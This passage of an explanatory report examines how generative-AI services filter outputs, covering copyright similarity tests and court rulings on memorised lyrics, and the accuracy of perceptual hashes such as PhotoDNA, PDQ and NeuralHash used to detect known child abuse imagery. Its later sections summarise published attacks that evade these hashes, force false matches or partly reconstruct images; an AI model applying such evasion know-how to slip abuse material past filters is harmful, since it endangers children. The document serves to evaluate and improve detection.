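The models also produced thousands of words that the measure did not count but that a copyright owner might object to. In an excerpt from GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones*, a shadow comes out of the trees towards the same young lord as in the novel, but the longest run of words shared with the original passage is five. A list of the novel's n-grams would catch almost none of this kind of borrowing. Ahmed and colleagues noticed similar reuse of characters and plots in the output of all four systems, but did not measure how common it was.

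### Pictures

A picture has no words to count, so a filter has to compare descriptions of whole images. One option is a copy-detection embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. Developers alter a picture by cropping it, changing its colours or pasting text over it, then train the network to give all the versions nearly the same numbers and other pictures different ones. The filter compares a generated picture's numbers with those of the listed originals, using the same cosine formula as for text. Researchers who study memorisation in image models have long counted inexact copies as memorisation. Ippolito and colleagues note that in some experiments a training image counts as recovered if a person can identify it.

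The developers' choice of training examples determines what counts as a copy. A network trained on altered versions of single pictures should treat photographs of two different hamburgers as different, while one trained to recognise subjects should treat them as similar. Grouping pictures by subject is useless for finding a stolen photograph but helpful for finding a cartoon character in a new pose.

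A company that wants to block a character can train a classifier on many pictures of it, but the classifier can't determine whether the user owns the rights or is making a lawful parody. It may also flag a photo of a child dressed as the character in a home-made costume.

Styles are harder still to detect, since a generated picture may share a painter's way of handling light without resembling any of the painter's canvases. Even perfect detection of a style would not establish infringement, because copyright generally protects particular works and not an artist's style.

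### Music

An audio fingerprint typically records which pitches are loudest at each moment of a recording and how far apart in time those peaks fall. A program looks up combinations of peaks in an index, so it can recognise a song from a few seconds of noisy sound. A music generator can use these fingerprints to check whether a recording uploaded by a user, or a track it has generated, contains part of a listed recording.

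If a generator produces a new recording of a well-known song with a different voice, speed and instruments, most of the peaks will change, but listeners will still recognise the song. To catch this, a filter has to extract the melody and compare the pitch steps between its notes, which stay the same when the key changes. Short melodic phrases recur in many unrelated songs, so this method has the same threshold problem as comparing sentences.

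In a recent German case about this kind of copying, the collecting society GEMA sued the music generator Suno over six compositions but not over the recordings of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The court forbade Suno to copy five of the works and the refrain of the sixth (LG München I, 2026). The law firm Bristows reports that Suno had argued that the works were not recognisable in its outputs and that GEMA's prompting had caused any similarity. The court rejected both arguments, but its judgment is not final.

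GEMA's prompts gave the title, lyrics and musical style of each song, but no melody. The news site PPC Land reports that GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times to produce the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". The other four songs took 4 to 14 attempts. If a close copy appears once in 176 attempts, a tester who enters the prompt ten times has only about a 6% chance of seeing it. Occasional tests are therefore likely to miss rare copies that checking every track could catch.

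### Why copyright's test is not a distance

The same Munich court had already ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, in a case that GEMA brought over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT, with its web search switched off, had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple questions, "sometimes exactly and sometimes in a slightly modified form" (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

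Under LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the test is whether a reader can recognise, in the new text, elements that express the original author's creative choices. The overall impression the two texts make is not decisive.

ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus of the song "36 Grad" exactly, then made up a first verse. The court treated the two answers as a single output and found that the invented verse did not make the chorus less recognisable. A BLEU score for the whole output would fall with every invented line, even though the copied chorus stayed the same.

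The court also protected a passage of only 15 words from Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". It pointed to the repeated opening word of each line and to the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility. Both passages exceed Microsoft's limit of 11 words for lyrics, so Microsoft's detector should flag them if it knows the songs. But the court's reasoning depended on how original the words were, which a word limit cannot measure. The museum notice is almost as long as the Grönemeyer passage but involves hardly any creative choices to protect.

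Whether one text counts as a copy of another can also depend on facts that appear in neither. Two songwriters who independently think of the same line have not copied each other, even though any similarity measure would rate their lines as identical. OpenAI argued that its outputs should not count as copies because a machine had generated them partly at random. LG München I rejected any comparison with independent creation, because OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics and the models had memorised them.

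Legal responsibility also depends on how the user obtained the text. To demonstrate that users can provoke an output, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who steers a chatbot in this way, but it held OpenAI responsible for the disputed outputs because GEMA had simply asked for the lyrics. The legal result for the same words could therefore depend on the prompt, which a filter that checks only the output cannot take into account.

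A similarity score can help a company find passages worth reviewing, but a score above the threshold doesn't establish that a passage infringes copyright.

The legal standard may also change. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons also described it as under appeal in August 2026. In the English case between Getty Images and Stability AI, the High Court found no memorisation in the image model, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear an appeal in November 2026. Simmons & Simmons expect the outcome of such cases to depend heavily on the particular model, how the company trained it and how it generates outputs.

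## How perceptual hashes recognise a known image

A filter for child sexual abuse imagery can have a simpler task than one for copyright, because it only has to check whether a picture is a copy of one that somebody has already confirmed as illegal. Copies often differ from the original because apps and websites compress, shrink and convert the pictures people share. Any of these changes gives the file a new cryptographic hash.

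Perceptual hashes avoid this problem by discarding detail. A program first converts each picture to a standard form, usually small and grey, so that its original size and file format matter much less. It measures features of the converted picture, such as the brightness of each part or the edges between light and dark areas, and turns the measurements into a short code. It then looks for a listed code within the threshold distance of that code.

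### A 16-bit example

Suppose the standard form is a four-by-four version of Ofcom's grid. Each square has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and squares brighter than the average become ones. The table shows a picture that is light on the left and dark on the right, before and after someone adds 20 to the brightness of every square, up to the maximum of 255.

| Row | Original | Code | Brightened | Code |
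|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250, 240, 120, 60 | 1100 | 255, 255, 140, 80 | 1100 |
| 2 | 245, 230, 110, 50 | 1100 | 255, 250, 130, 70 | 1100 |
| 3 | 200, 133, 90, 40 | 1000 | 220, 153, 110, 60 | 1100 |
| 4 | 180, 100, 70, 30 | 1000 | 200, 120, 90, 50 | 1000 |

If every square had gained the full 20, the average would also have risen by 20 and the code would have stayed the same. But three squares hit the maximum, so the average rose only from 134.25 to about 152.4. The second square in the third row therefore went from just below the average to just above it, which changed one bit.

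The number of differing bits, known as the Hamming distance, is 1 here, so the brightened picture still matches at a threshold of 2.

Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 codes, which means many unrelated pictures would share the same code. The usual version of this method, which uses an eight-by-eight grid, is fast to compute but still handles many kinds of edit poorly, according to Ofcom. The hashes that large companies have developed use longer codes or better features.

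### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009. Microsoft has never published the full specification, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, infers that the program shrinks a grey copy of the picture to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block, it adds up how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers from 0 to 255. The 144 numbers from all the blocks, at eight bits each, make a code of 1,152 bits.

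The usual way to compare two PhotoDNA codes x and y is the Euclidean distance,

d(x, y) = √(Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²).

Microsoft has not disclosed its distance measure or threshold. Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175. At 150, two codes match even if each of their 144 numbers differs by 12.5, because the Euclidean distance between them is √(144 × 12.5²) = 150.

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, mentions another proposal, which adds up the differences without squaring them and sets the limit at 1,800. That also allows an average difference of 12.5 per number, but the two rules are equivalent only when the differences are all the same size. Squaring gives large differences extra weight, so the limit of 1,800 accepts every pair that the Euclidean threshold of 150 accepts, and some others. Two companies using different rules could therefore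 run the same hash function on the same picture and disagree about whether it matches a known image.

Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ as free software in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits pHash, an older open hash, as an inspiration, though the company wrote PDQ from scratch. According to the documentation of a version on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages, the program makes the picture grey, then blurs and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves capture gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and fine waves capture details such as the weave of a cloth. PDQ keeps the values of 256 broad waves and records a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

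The program also calculates a quality score, because a nearly blank picture has too few features for a reliable code. The recommended threshold for a match is a Hamming distance of 31 bits out of 256. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) measured how far apart unrelated pictures usually are by comparing about 50 million pairs of Flickr photographs. Their PDQ codes differed by 128 bits on average, as random codes would, with a standard deviation of about eight. The threshold is almost twelve standard deviations below that average. Two random codes would practically never be that close, but real pictures aren't random and can resemble each other.

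Apple introduced NeuralHash in 2021 for a plan, since withdrawn, to check photos being uploaded to iCloud. NeuralHash uses a neural network instead of hand-designed features. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes training the network to tell altered copies of a picture from different pictures, much as other copy-detection networks are trained.

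For each picture, the network produces an embedding z. NeuralHash shortens it to 96 bits with 96 hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries through the space of possible embeddings. Each bit records the side of one boundary on which the picture falls:

bit i = 1 if wᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where wᵢ is the direction at right angles to the boundary. If the boundaries are random, the chance that one of them separates two pictures is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their embeddings. Two pictures 15° apart should therefore differ in about 96 × 15/180 = 8 bits, and two at right angles in about 48. The Hamming distance is a rough measure of the same angle that cosine similarity uses.

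Educated Guesswork, a blog that examined Apple's system, describes it as requiring identical codes, which amounts to a threshold of zero, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing close matches too. With a threshold of zero, the system would recognise an altered copy only if the network kept it on the same side of all 96 boundaries as the original. It could miss even an unaltered picture, because small rounding errors build up over the network's more than 200 layers and can make two iPhones compute slightly different codes.

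| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 96 bits |
| Features | Edges in 36 blocks | Broad wave patterns | Learned by a network |
| Distance | Undisclosed, usually taken as Euclidean | Hamming | Hamming, if close matches count |
| Threshold | Undisclosed; Steinebach suggests 150–175 | 31 bits | Zero, or unspecified close matches |
| Users | NCMEC, Microsoft, Gmail, Facebook, Reddit, Discord and many others | Meta, and anyone who downloads it | On Apple devices, purpose undisclosed |

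### Where hashes and learned models overlap

Like a classifier, NeuralHash learned from examples, but it learned to recognise versions of the same picture rather than categories of pictures. Its hashes are useful for filtering only when compared with a list. The same network would find film posters if it were given a list of film posters. Steinebach similarly notes that PhotoDNA would work equally well on any other kind of content.

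Meta's design document for PDQ, which Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces in part, orders matching methods by how deeply they analyse a picture, from cryptographic hashes, through "syntactic" methods such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, to "semantic" methods that use machine learning. NeuralHash is hard to place on this scale because it uses machine learning to find copies.

A network trained to recognise copies of a picture can still pick up something about its subject. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed NeuralHash codes for 30,000 pictures without people and found that each of the 96 bits was 1 in 35% to 65% of the codes. For 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, 30 of the bits fell outside that range, so the code carries some information about whether a picture shows a face. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also cite experiments in which researchers guessed a picture's category from its code,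 succeeding up to 52% of the time for some categories.

Hand-designed hashes can also reflect an image's subject matter. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA gave similar codes to different photographs from the same series, such as several of giraffes that had moved their heads between shots. Such a match is an error in a filter meant to find only copies, but it might help an investigator looking for more pictures of the same scene.

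Learning can also improve the comparison of hand-designed codes. Hamming distance weights every bit equally, although some bits may survive edits better than others. McKeown, Aaby and Steyven (2024), in *PHASER*, explored learning a weight wᵢ for each bit from examples, so that the distance between codes a and b becomes Σ wᵢ|aᵢ − bᵢ|.

### How well the codes survive ordinary changes

McKeown and Buchanan altered 250,000 of the Flickr photographs and compared each result with its original. The table converts their average distances into bits.

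| Change | PDQ (of 256 bits) | NeuralHash (of 96 bits) | Identical NeuralHash codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression to 30% quality | 2.4 | 0.8 | 49% |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6.1 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Windows thumbnail | 18.5 | 7.8 | 1% |
| Small watermark in a corner | 26.3 | 5.3 | 4% |

PDQ's threshold of 31 easily covers typical compression and enlargement. It is less certain to cover watermarks, because their average distance is already close to the threshold and the results varied widely. This result qualifies Ofcom's view that perceptual hashes generally cope well with small logos. NeuralHash's performance also depends on the threshold. Its codes stayed close after every change in the table, but a filter that accepted only identical codes would have missed half of the compressed pictures and nearly all of the thumbnails (last column).

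McKeown and Buchanan could not include PhotoDNA, because Microsoft controls access to it. Steinebach tested it on 40,000 photographs from a public research collection. After compression to 30% quality, 98.3% of the copies were within a distance of 150 of their originals, and 99.2% were within 175. Reducing the pictures' size had almost the same effect, as one would expect, since PhotoDNA shrinks every picture to 26 by 26 pixels anyway.

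Cropping and other changes that move a picture's contents within its frame are harder for all three hashes to handle, because much of each code depends on where things are. NeuralHash was the least affected of the hashes McKeown and Buchanan tested. A service can partly compensate by computing codes for several versions of an upload, and in 2023 Microsoft announced an update that handles mirrored and rotated pictures.

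Both studies mostly tested one change at a time, whereas a picture that has circulated for years may have gone through dozens. They also started with copies the researchers had made. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used near-duplicates that already existed in a collection of celebrity portraits, PhotoDNA missed far more.

The best threshold also depends on the length of the list, since a longer list creates more chances of a false match. Steinebach therefore warns that a threshold of 150 to 175 may be too loose for a service that checks billions of pictures.

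### Who decides what goes on a list

People decide whether a listed picture is illegal. NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list for companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to take part.

The IWF's list held 3,224,085 hashes at that time, and 54 IWF members subscribed to it. The IWF's *All-time hash data* describes how an assessor views every item and grades its severity, and how a separate team checks the grades. Age is often the hardest to judge, especially with 16- and 17-year-olds. The IWF can draw on a British government database in which the police may already have identified the victim.

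These totals can't simply be added up, because companies can also get the IWF's PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC, under an agreement described in the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. Companies also contribute hashes of material they find themselves. Google has contributed about 2.6 million hashes to NCMEC's database, according to its *Transparency Report*.

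A company needs both a list of hashes and software that can use it. OpenAI recommends NCMEC and the IWF to developers as sources of lists, and names PhotoDNA, PDQ and Thorn's Safer among the matching tools. The software must suit the list, because hashes made by one function can't be matched against those made by another. Ofcom knows of no way to convert a list, so changing to a better hash function means computing every hash again, which is possible only if someone still has the original pictures.

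Lists also differ in what they cover. NCMEC has a separate list for "exploitative" content, which shows identified victims but may not be illegal in itself, so a match with that list does not prove a crime.

NCMEC has had its main list audited once by an outside firm. In late 2023, nine moderators from Concentrix, a content moderation company, reviewed each of the 538,922 images and videos then on the list twice (Concentrix, 2024). They objected to 59, or about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition in US law, five were cartoons, two were videos that would not play, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

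The result is reassuring, but the moderators worked fast. The audit lasted eight weeks, so each moderator made about 3,000 reviews per working day. They spent 40% to 65% of their time reviewing, which leaves roughly four to six seconds per item if they worked eight-hour days. That may be enough for a picture of a small child, but it is very little time to judge whether someone is 17 or 18. The list has also changed since the audit.

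### Why lists lag behind

A filter can match a new picture only after someone has found and reported it, analysts have confirmed it, and companies have downloaded the updated list. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, each after an assessor had reviewed it.

Lists are still useful because old material keeps circulating. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Of the 29.4 million images companies reported to it in 2025, fewer than half were unique. NCMEC's *Briefly* cites Google's estimate that about 90% of the imagery Google reports is already known. A company that relies heavily on matching will mostly find what is on its lists, so this figure doesn't measure how much of all abuse imagery online is known.

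Image generators make the delay more serious because they can produce a different picture for every request. Building a separate list of AI-generated material, such as the one NCMEC now offers, requires someone to notice that a picture is AI-generated, and companies seldom record this. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000.

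The older lists are also useful for image generators, because some users upload existing abuse imagery. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 145,000 reports of people using AI tools to engage with or alter such files. If a file is on a list, the service can block the upload before its model produces anything.

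## How often perceptual hashes fail, by accident and under attack

According to official descriptions, the two best-known perceptual hashes extremely rarely produce collisions, in which a picture matches the code of a different one. The usual figure for PhotoDNA is one in 50 billion. For the system in which Apple planned to use NeuralHash, the figure is one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year.

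### One in 50 billion

The PhotoDNA figure comes from Hany Farid, a computer scientist who developed the hash with Microsoft. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), his written testimony to a committee of the US Congress, he gave PhotoDNA "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but offered no data and described no test. He was contrasting PhotoDNA with a Facebook classifier that could tell broccoli from marijuana 91% of the time.

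Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set this number in 2008, before the testimony, as a requirement for any technology they might adopt, and that they also required it to classify at least 99% of abuse images correctly. When an interviewer listed these requirements on the SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), Farid said that any one of them would have been impossible to meet, then or now. He seems to have meant recognising abuse in any picture, rather than the easier task of matching known images.

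The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) describes the rate as an estimate "based on testing", but cites only Farid's testimony. The Commission's next report of the same title (2025) repeats the figure and again cites only that testimony. ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, instead puts the likelihood of a false positive at one in 10 billion. Steinebach mentions an NCMEC study with a claimed rate of less than one in a trillion and under 2% of copies missed, but advises caution because the details are missing.

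It is also unclear whether the 50 billion refers to pictures checked or to comparisons between a picture and a single listed hash. If it refers to pictures, a service that receives a billion a day should see one false match every 50 days. If it refers to comparisons, checking against a list as long as NCMEC's, with 12.1 million hashes, would produce a false match for about one picture in 4,100, or more than 240,000 a day on the same service.

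### Apple's plan and its one in a trillion

Apple (2021) published much more about its own figure. Under Apple's plan, an iPhone would compute the NeuralHash code of each photo on its way to iCloud and compare it with an encrypted list stored on the phone. The phone would then attach an encrypted voucher to the photo, containing a small version of the picture and the result of the comparison, which the phone could not read. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photos only after the account passed a set number of matches, initially 30.

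Apple would then run a second, independent hash on the small versions, and an employee would look at them before the company closed the account and reported it to NCMEC. The list would contain only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had supplied independently. This was meant to stop any one government from adding other pictures.

To measure the error rate, Apple checked 100 million photographs that were not abuse material against hashes of NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. As a safety margin, Apple then assumed a rate of one in a million. It described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one. As Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains, Apple also assumed a photo library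 bigger than any customer's, then calculated how many matches to require to keep the risk of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

The calculation is easy to check. If each of n photos has a probability p of matching falsely, the expected number of false matches is λ = np. As long as λ is well below k, the chance of at least k false matches is roughly

λ^k e^(−λ) / k!.

If each photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance of at least 30 false matches reaches one in a trillion only when a library holds nearly six million photos. For an ordinary library, the chance is far smaller.

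The formula assumes that false matches are independent, but one person's photos often resemble each other. A parent may take 40 nearly identical pictures of a child on a beach. If one happens to match a listed code, several others may match too. Apple's test counted pictures, not accounts, so it doesn't show how often false matches cluster this way. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the photographs or the list.

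The one-in-a-trillion figure also describes the whole system, including its threshold of 30 matches, so it does not apply to a service that uses the same hash but blocks an upload after a single match.

Apple announced in December 2022 that it had cancelled the plan.

### Two hundred thousand faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested both hashes on photographs that nobody had altered to fool them. They used 202,599 celebrity portraits from the public CelebA collection and an equally large set of pictures without people. Within each set, they looked for different pictures with matching codes. They inspected the matches themselves and didn't count a match as an error when they couldn't decide whether the two pictures were alike.

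Both hashes produced collisions among the faces, but neither did in the set without people. The researchers counted a NeuralHash collision only when two codes were identical. For PhotoDNA, they used the lowest and highest thresholds in the range that Steinebach suggested.

| | NeuralHash, identical codes | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between different faces | 12 | 1 | 32 |
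| Share of images involved (false positives) | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Images hashed before the first collision | About 70,000 | About 130,000 | About 25,000 |
| Similar images missed (false negatives) | 64.7% | 24.1% | 17.8% |

If NeuralHash's 96 bits were random, the first collision should appear only after about 2^48 images, or 280 trillion. It came much sooner partly because, for faces, some bits are noticeably more often 1 than 0, or the reverse. That bias alone would lower the expected number only to about 12 trillion. The rest of the gap comes from bits that vary together. Among the faces, 14% of bit pairs agreed or disagreed more often than independent bits should, compared with 0.2% in the set without people. Celebrity portraits have similar layouts, with a head in the middle and a plain background, so the hash has less to distinguish them by.

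Blurring made NeuralHash less reliable. When the researchers blurred the portraits heavily, the share involved in collisions rose to 0.29%, and in two cases five different pictures had the same code. When they blurred only the face, as abusers sometimes do to hide who they are, collisions became rarer but NeuralHash missed 77.3% of similar pictures.

The study describes its NeuralHash collisions as the first natural ones (between unaltered pictures), but Roboflow, an image-recognition software company, had already found two pairs of different pictures with identical codes. The study's larger contribution is counting collisions in a set of known size, which makes it possible to estimate a rate. It also found a PhotoDNA collision at a distance of 144, whereas an earlier analysis had found none below 200.

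### From a test set to a list of millions

A service needs to know how often a new picture will match something on its list, which may be far longer than the test set. To estimate this, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated each hash's "effective bits". This is the length of a perfectly random code that would produce as many collisions as the real hash did. With n′ effective bits, two different pictures match with a probability of 1 in 2^n′. If q of the N pictures in a set match a different picture, then

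n′ ≈ −log₂(1 − (1 − q/N)^(1/(N−1))).

The researchers left out 4,629 near-duplicates, so N is 197,970. At a threshold of 150, one pair of faces collided, so q is 2. The formula gives 34.2 effective bits, or one false match in about 20 billion comparisons. This restates the test result, since 197,970 pictures make about 20 billion pairs and one pair collided.

The chance that a new picture falsely matches at least one of M listed codes is

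P = 1 − (1 − 2^(−n′))^M ≈ M / 2^n′.

With a list of 10 million face images, about one face image in 2,000 would match falsely (10 million divided by about 19.7 billion, or 0.05%).

| | NeuralHash, identical codes | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | 96 bits | 1,152 bits | 1,152 bits |
| Effective bits | 30.7 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| False matches, list of 1 million | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.16% |
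| False matches, list of 10 million | 0.55% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| False matches, list of 100 million | 5.46% | 0.51% | 16.1% |

PhotoDNA's code is twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, but PhotoDNA does worse at a threshold of 175. A long code offers little protection if the threshold is so loose that a huge number of codes count as matches for each listed one.

The estimate of 34.2 bits is uncertain because it comes from one collision. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying collision rate runs from about one in 800 billion comparisons to one in 3.5 billion. With a list of 10 million, the share of face images that match falsely could therefore be anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.3%. The estimate for a threshold of 175 is less uncertain because it comes from 32 collisions.

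Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that both hashes fall short of one in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. This is true if the figure refers to pictures checked, which is the natural reading of the 2008 requirement. If it refers to comparisons, the test at a threshold of 150 is compatible with the official claim, because one in 50 billion is well inside the confidence interval. At a threshold of 175, the rate is about one in 600 million comparisons, which contradicts the claim on either reading.

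### How far the result applies

The calculation treats both the new picture and everything on the list as portraits like those in CelebA. Most of these are frontal views of celebrities, and more than 70% show white people. Real uploads include landscapes, pets and screenshots, and abuse images vary more than publicity photographs. The researchers asked organisations that hold abuse material to help with a more realistic test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper.

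Apple's test suggests that the rate for celebrity faces doesn't carry over to real lists. At 30.7 effective bits, even a list of 100,000 codes should have produced nearly 30 false matches among Apple's 500,000 pornographic pictures, and Apple found none. The result for pictures without people also suggests this, but it can't confirm a rate of one in 50 billion, because a hash that collides on average once in 10 billion comparisons would still have about a 13% chance of producing no collisions in 20 billion comparisons.

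Figures from companies also suggest a lower rate in practice. The European Commission reports that Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. If one item in 2,000 had matched falsely, Microsoft would have had about 4.8 million false matches, or more than 180 for every real one. Microsoft didn't give the Commission an error rate, but Google reported that its reviewers confirmed all but 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching flagged that year. Google's figure doesn't separate perceptual hashes from cryptographic ones, which hardly ever match by accident, so it doesn't show how well the perceptual ones perform.

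The high estimates may be more relevant to an AI service that mostly edits portraits, if its list also contains many similar portraits. Its error rate would also depend on its threshold. The PhotoDNA results at thresholds of 150 and 175 differ by a factor of about 30, and Microsoft keeps its own setting secret. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested the proposal to add up the differences without squaring them, and PhotoDNA did worse.

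The 4,629 images that the researchers expected to match include identical pictures and pictures with a different colour filter, but also separate photographs of a person in a very similar pose, which a filter for copies doesn't have to match. Some of the 24.1% that PhotoDNA missed may therefore not be mistakes, which would help to explain why Steinebach found that it missed fewer than 2% of compressed copies. NeuralHash's miss rate of 64.7% would also have been lower if the researchers had accepted close codes as well as identical ones, but it would also have produced more false matches.

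Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. Microsoft began discussing the weaknesses with them, and the researchers say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. Apple had already replaced NeuralHash on Macs with a new version around the end of 2023, without explanation. When the researchers tested the new version, it produced 12 collisions among the unblurred faces, the same number as the old one, and more than 1,000 among the heavily blurred faces, up from 270.

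### Deliberate attacks

Accidental errors depend on which pictures people upload, but an attacker can cause errors deliberately by altering a picture to change its code. Researchers have studied attackers who try to get a listed picture past the filter, make a harmless picture match, or work out what a listed picture looks like from its code.

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye (2021) got more than 99.9% of images past perceptual hashes while preserving their content. They estimated that thresholds loose enough to make such evasion harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day.

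Struppek and colleagues (2021) altered pictures imperceptibly so that their NeuralHash codes matched those of different pictures. Someone could incriminate an innocent person by sending them a harmless picture altered to match a listed one. Apple had anticipated this attack and included a second hash in its system to guard against it.

Hawkes and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed pictures from the hashes used by services that help people remove intimate images of themselves from the internet. This conflicts with the European Commission's statement that nobody can recreate an image from its hash. If hashes reveal something about the pictures, organisations have to protect their hash lists much more carefully.

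*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) reports all three kinds of attack on PhotoDNA. The attacks had success rates at or close to 100%, though they could recover only rough shapes from a code. According to the security news site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version in use.

### Why one study found the hashes robust

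Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. Their attacker could submit pictures and see the resulting codes, but didn't know how the hash worked. They limited the number of attempts and how much the picture could visibly change.

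Under these conditions, Madden and colleagues could not make any of the 100 pictures they tested match a chosen target. The best evasion attack, made without inside knowledge, succeeded for 1% of pictures with PDQ, 28% with NeuralHash and 92% with PhotoDNA. "Robust" is therefore a fair description of PDQ in this test, but not of PhotoDNA. Randomly flipping a tenth of the bits in each code reduced the attack's success rate against PhotoDNA to 27%, but they don't report how many ordinary copies a filter would miss as a result.

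Earlier studies gave attackers more freedom. Madden and colleagues report that one study of forced matches allowed about two to four times as much visible change as theirs, and that some attacks used hundreds of thousands or even millions of attempts per picture, compared with at most 5,000 in their own study. The task is much easier for an attacker who can accept visible damage to the picture. Someone hiding a picture from a filter may accept some, but someone trying to trick a stranger into saving a picture needs it to look normal.

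The studies also defined success differently. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if more than 30% of the bits changed, which for PDQ means at least 77 of 256. Meta's recommended threshold is 31 bits, so a picture whose code changed by 40 bits would get past a real PDQ filter but count as a failed evasion in the study. The 1% may therefore be too low. Their stricter definition makes more sense for forced matches, where they required the two codes to differ in fewer than 10% of their bits. The earlier results they cite allowed up to 30%, a difference far too large for a real PDQ filter to count as a match.

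The attacker's knowledge matters most for hashes whose design is secret. Madden and colleagues justified their assumption about that knowledge by noting that Microsoft makes PhotoDNA's users sign non-disclosure agreements and that Apple had updated NeuralHash without publishing the details. The assumption is now out of date for PhotoDNA, because Deryck and colleagues have published a mathematical description of a function that gave the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. PDQ has been public from the start, and researchers extracted the original NeuralHash from an iPhone. Nobody had yet reverse-engineered the newer NeuralHash when Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it.

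A company that checks uploads on its own servers still has some advantages over one that scans pictures on users' phones, because it can keep its list and threshold private and limit how often a user tries again. But these measures don't stop an attacker who has a copy of the hash function from testing altered pictures on their own computer before uploading one. Yang, Liu and colleagues are working on a different defence in *CertPHash*, training perceptual hashes to offer mathematical guarantees against such changes.

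## Classifiers for abuse images that no list contains

A service needs a classifier to find abuse images that are too new to be on any hash list, such as a photograph taken yesterday or a picture that an image generator has just made.

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* counts 3,440 videos in 2025 and only 13 in 2024. Since the total rose by only about 1,000, the number of still images must have fallen, if the IWF counted both years in the same way.

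The number of AI-generated abuse images found has risen sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be nearly three times the 2025 total. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher figure for 2025, 4,586, which was 1% of all the abuse images the charity confirmed that year. These counts depend on what people report and what analysts find, so they don't measure how many such images exist.

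Some of the new pictures are fakes of real children. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have been made with AI.

UK law treats a realistic AI-generated abuse image like a photograph, so the IWF adds confirmed AI-generated images to its hash list. The list helps detect only copies of those images.

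### Training on pictures that the developers cannot see

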